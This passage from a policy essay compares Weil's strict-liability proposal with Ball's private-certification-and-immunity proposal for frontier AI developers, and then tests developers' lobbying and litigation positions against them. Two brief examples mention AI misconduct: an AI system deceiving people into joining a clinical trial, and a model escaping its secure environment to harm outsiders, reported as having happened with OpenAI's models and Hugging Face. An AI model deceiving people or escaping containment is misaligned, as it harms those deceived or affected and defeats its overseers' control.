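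Raising an argument in an early filing, alongside every other available defence, is easier to excuse than pressing it on appeal, where a win could bar many other claims.

### Weil's case for liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that liability can prevent even harms too large to compensate. It proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

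Current law is an obstacle because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual loss, and here the multiple is 200. The probability is also hard to establish. If the true figure were 0.02 percent, the punitive damages should total only $200 million. Weil answers that every safety rule depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury can at least study how a real system failed. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with stricter requirements as their models gain dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to satisfy an insurer or have enough capital to insure itself.

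Weil favours strict liability because he thinks courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. He expects courts to ask whether a developer followed standard safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. Strict liability would also spare developers a patchwork of compliance rules, since they would have the same reason in every state to make a model safe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite, to which strict liability already applies.

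Weil's plan depends on smaller accidents happening before large ones. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledged that companies might learn to eliminate the accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court also could not easily hold a developer liable for a release that pushed a rival to be less careful.

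### Ball's case for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing the role of lawsuits instead. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and, once certified, receive immunity from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission revoked a body's licence for being too lax, every developer certified by that body would also lose its immunity, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

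Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer that had to pay for every misuse of AI could not survive. He also considers lawsuits inefficient, because only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the US scheme for vaccine injuries. One weakness of the telephone comparison is that a phone company does not compose what the caller says.

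Immunity would also bar claims based on ordinary carelessness. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms?* makes this objection to SB 813, a similarly designed California bill, arguing that broad immunity removes the main incentive for safety and puts a heavy burden on the certifiers.

But Ball's immunity would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. His example of such harm is a model that escapes its secure environment and harms outsiders, much as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face the following year. He also suggests a version in which full immunity would apply only to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. By contrast, the Illinois shield that OpenAI briefly backed protected developers only from liability for harms above a high threshold.

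### One company under both proposals

Suppose a developer supports independent audits for catastrophic risk, opposes a state law requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and defends itself against a lawsuit from the family of an injured chatbot user.

Under Weil's reasoning, audits would supplement liability. He distrusts prescriptive rules, so the company could oppose the discrimination law if it accepted liability for discriminatory results. Weil thinks liability matters most for people like a rejected job applicant, who is not the developer's customer and cannot punish it by switching to a competitor. In the injury suit, the company could dispute causation, but under strict liability it could not avoid responsibility by showing that it had been careful. Weil thinks competition gives users some protection, but a suicidal teenager who is attached to a chatbot is unlikely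 to compare it with other products.

Ball's reasoning would also let the company oppose the discrimination law. He criticizes Colorado's act as an example of rules that add procedural burdens before any harm has occurred without settling what responsible use looks like. But he would leave civil rights suits in place unless the certifiers also covered bias. Certification might not end the injury suit either, because the immunity applies to misuse, and Ball called the Raine case the tort system "working as designed".

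The company's three positions can therefore be coherent or not, depending on its reasons. The table assumes that it supports audits throughout.

| Reason for opposing the discrimination law | Defence in the injury suit | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law already applies to developers | The chatbot did not cause the injury | Yes, if the company accepts civil rights claims against itself |
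| Existing law is enough | Existing law does not apply to chatbots | No |
| Employers control hiring decisions | The user broke the terms of use | Only if the company accepts responsibility for misuse it could foresee and for faults in its design |
| State rules differ too much | The chatbot did not cause the injury | Yes, if it would accept a similar federal duty |
| Audits should replace liability | The company passed its audit | Not for Weil; for Ball, only if the claim concerns misuse and the auditor covered that risk |

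### Whether developers act on the principle

OpenAI departed from the narrower principle in Illinois when it backed shielding developers from liability for catastrophes with almost no binding duties in return. It came closer to the principle when it endorsed mandatory audits there. Anthropic supported those audits and opposed the shield, which fits the principle well, but it also belongs to a coalition that opposes disclosing training data, which is inconsistent with the principle.

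In March 2025, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. By June 2026, it was proposing a federally supervised regulator for frontier developers, with yearly audits of their procedures and, later, audits of their models. These would be binding duties in advance, as the principle requires. But the industry would fund the regulator and hold some seats on its board, and the audit reports would be confidential. Gondwe argues that such a body would need a majority of public-interest members and should publish summaries of its findings.

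On present harms, the principle requires less of developers than their critics do, because it allows them to contest any claim they think is wrong. But under it they must accept that tort law covers chatbots and argue only about what happened. OpenAI went beyond those limits in the Raine case, and so did the defence in the Garcia case.
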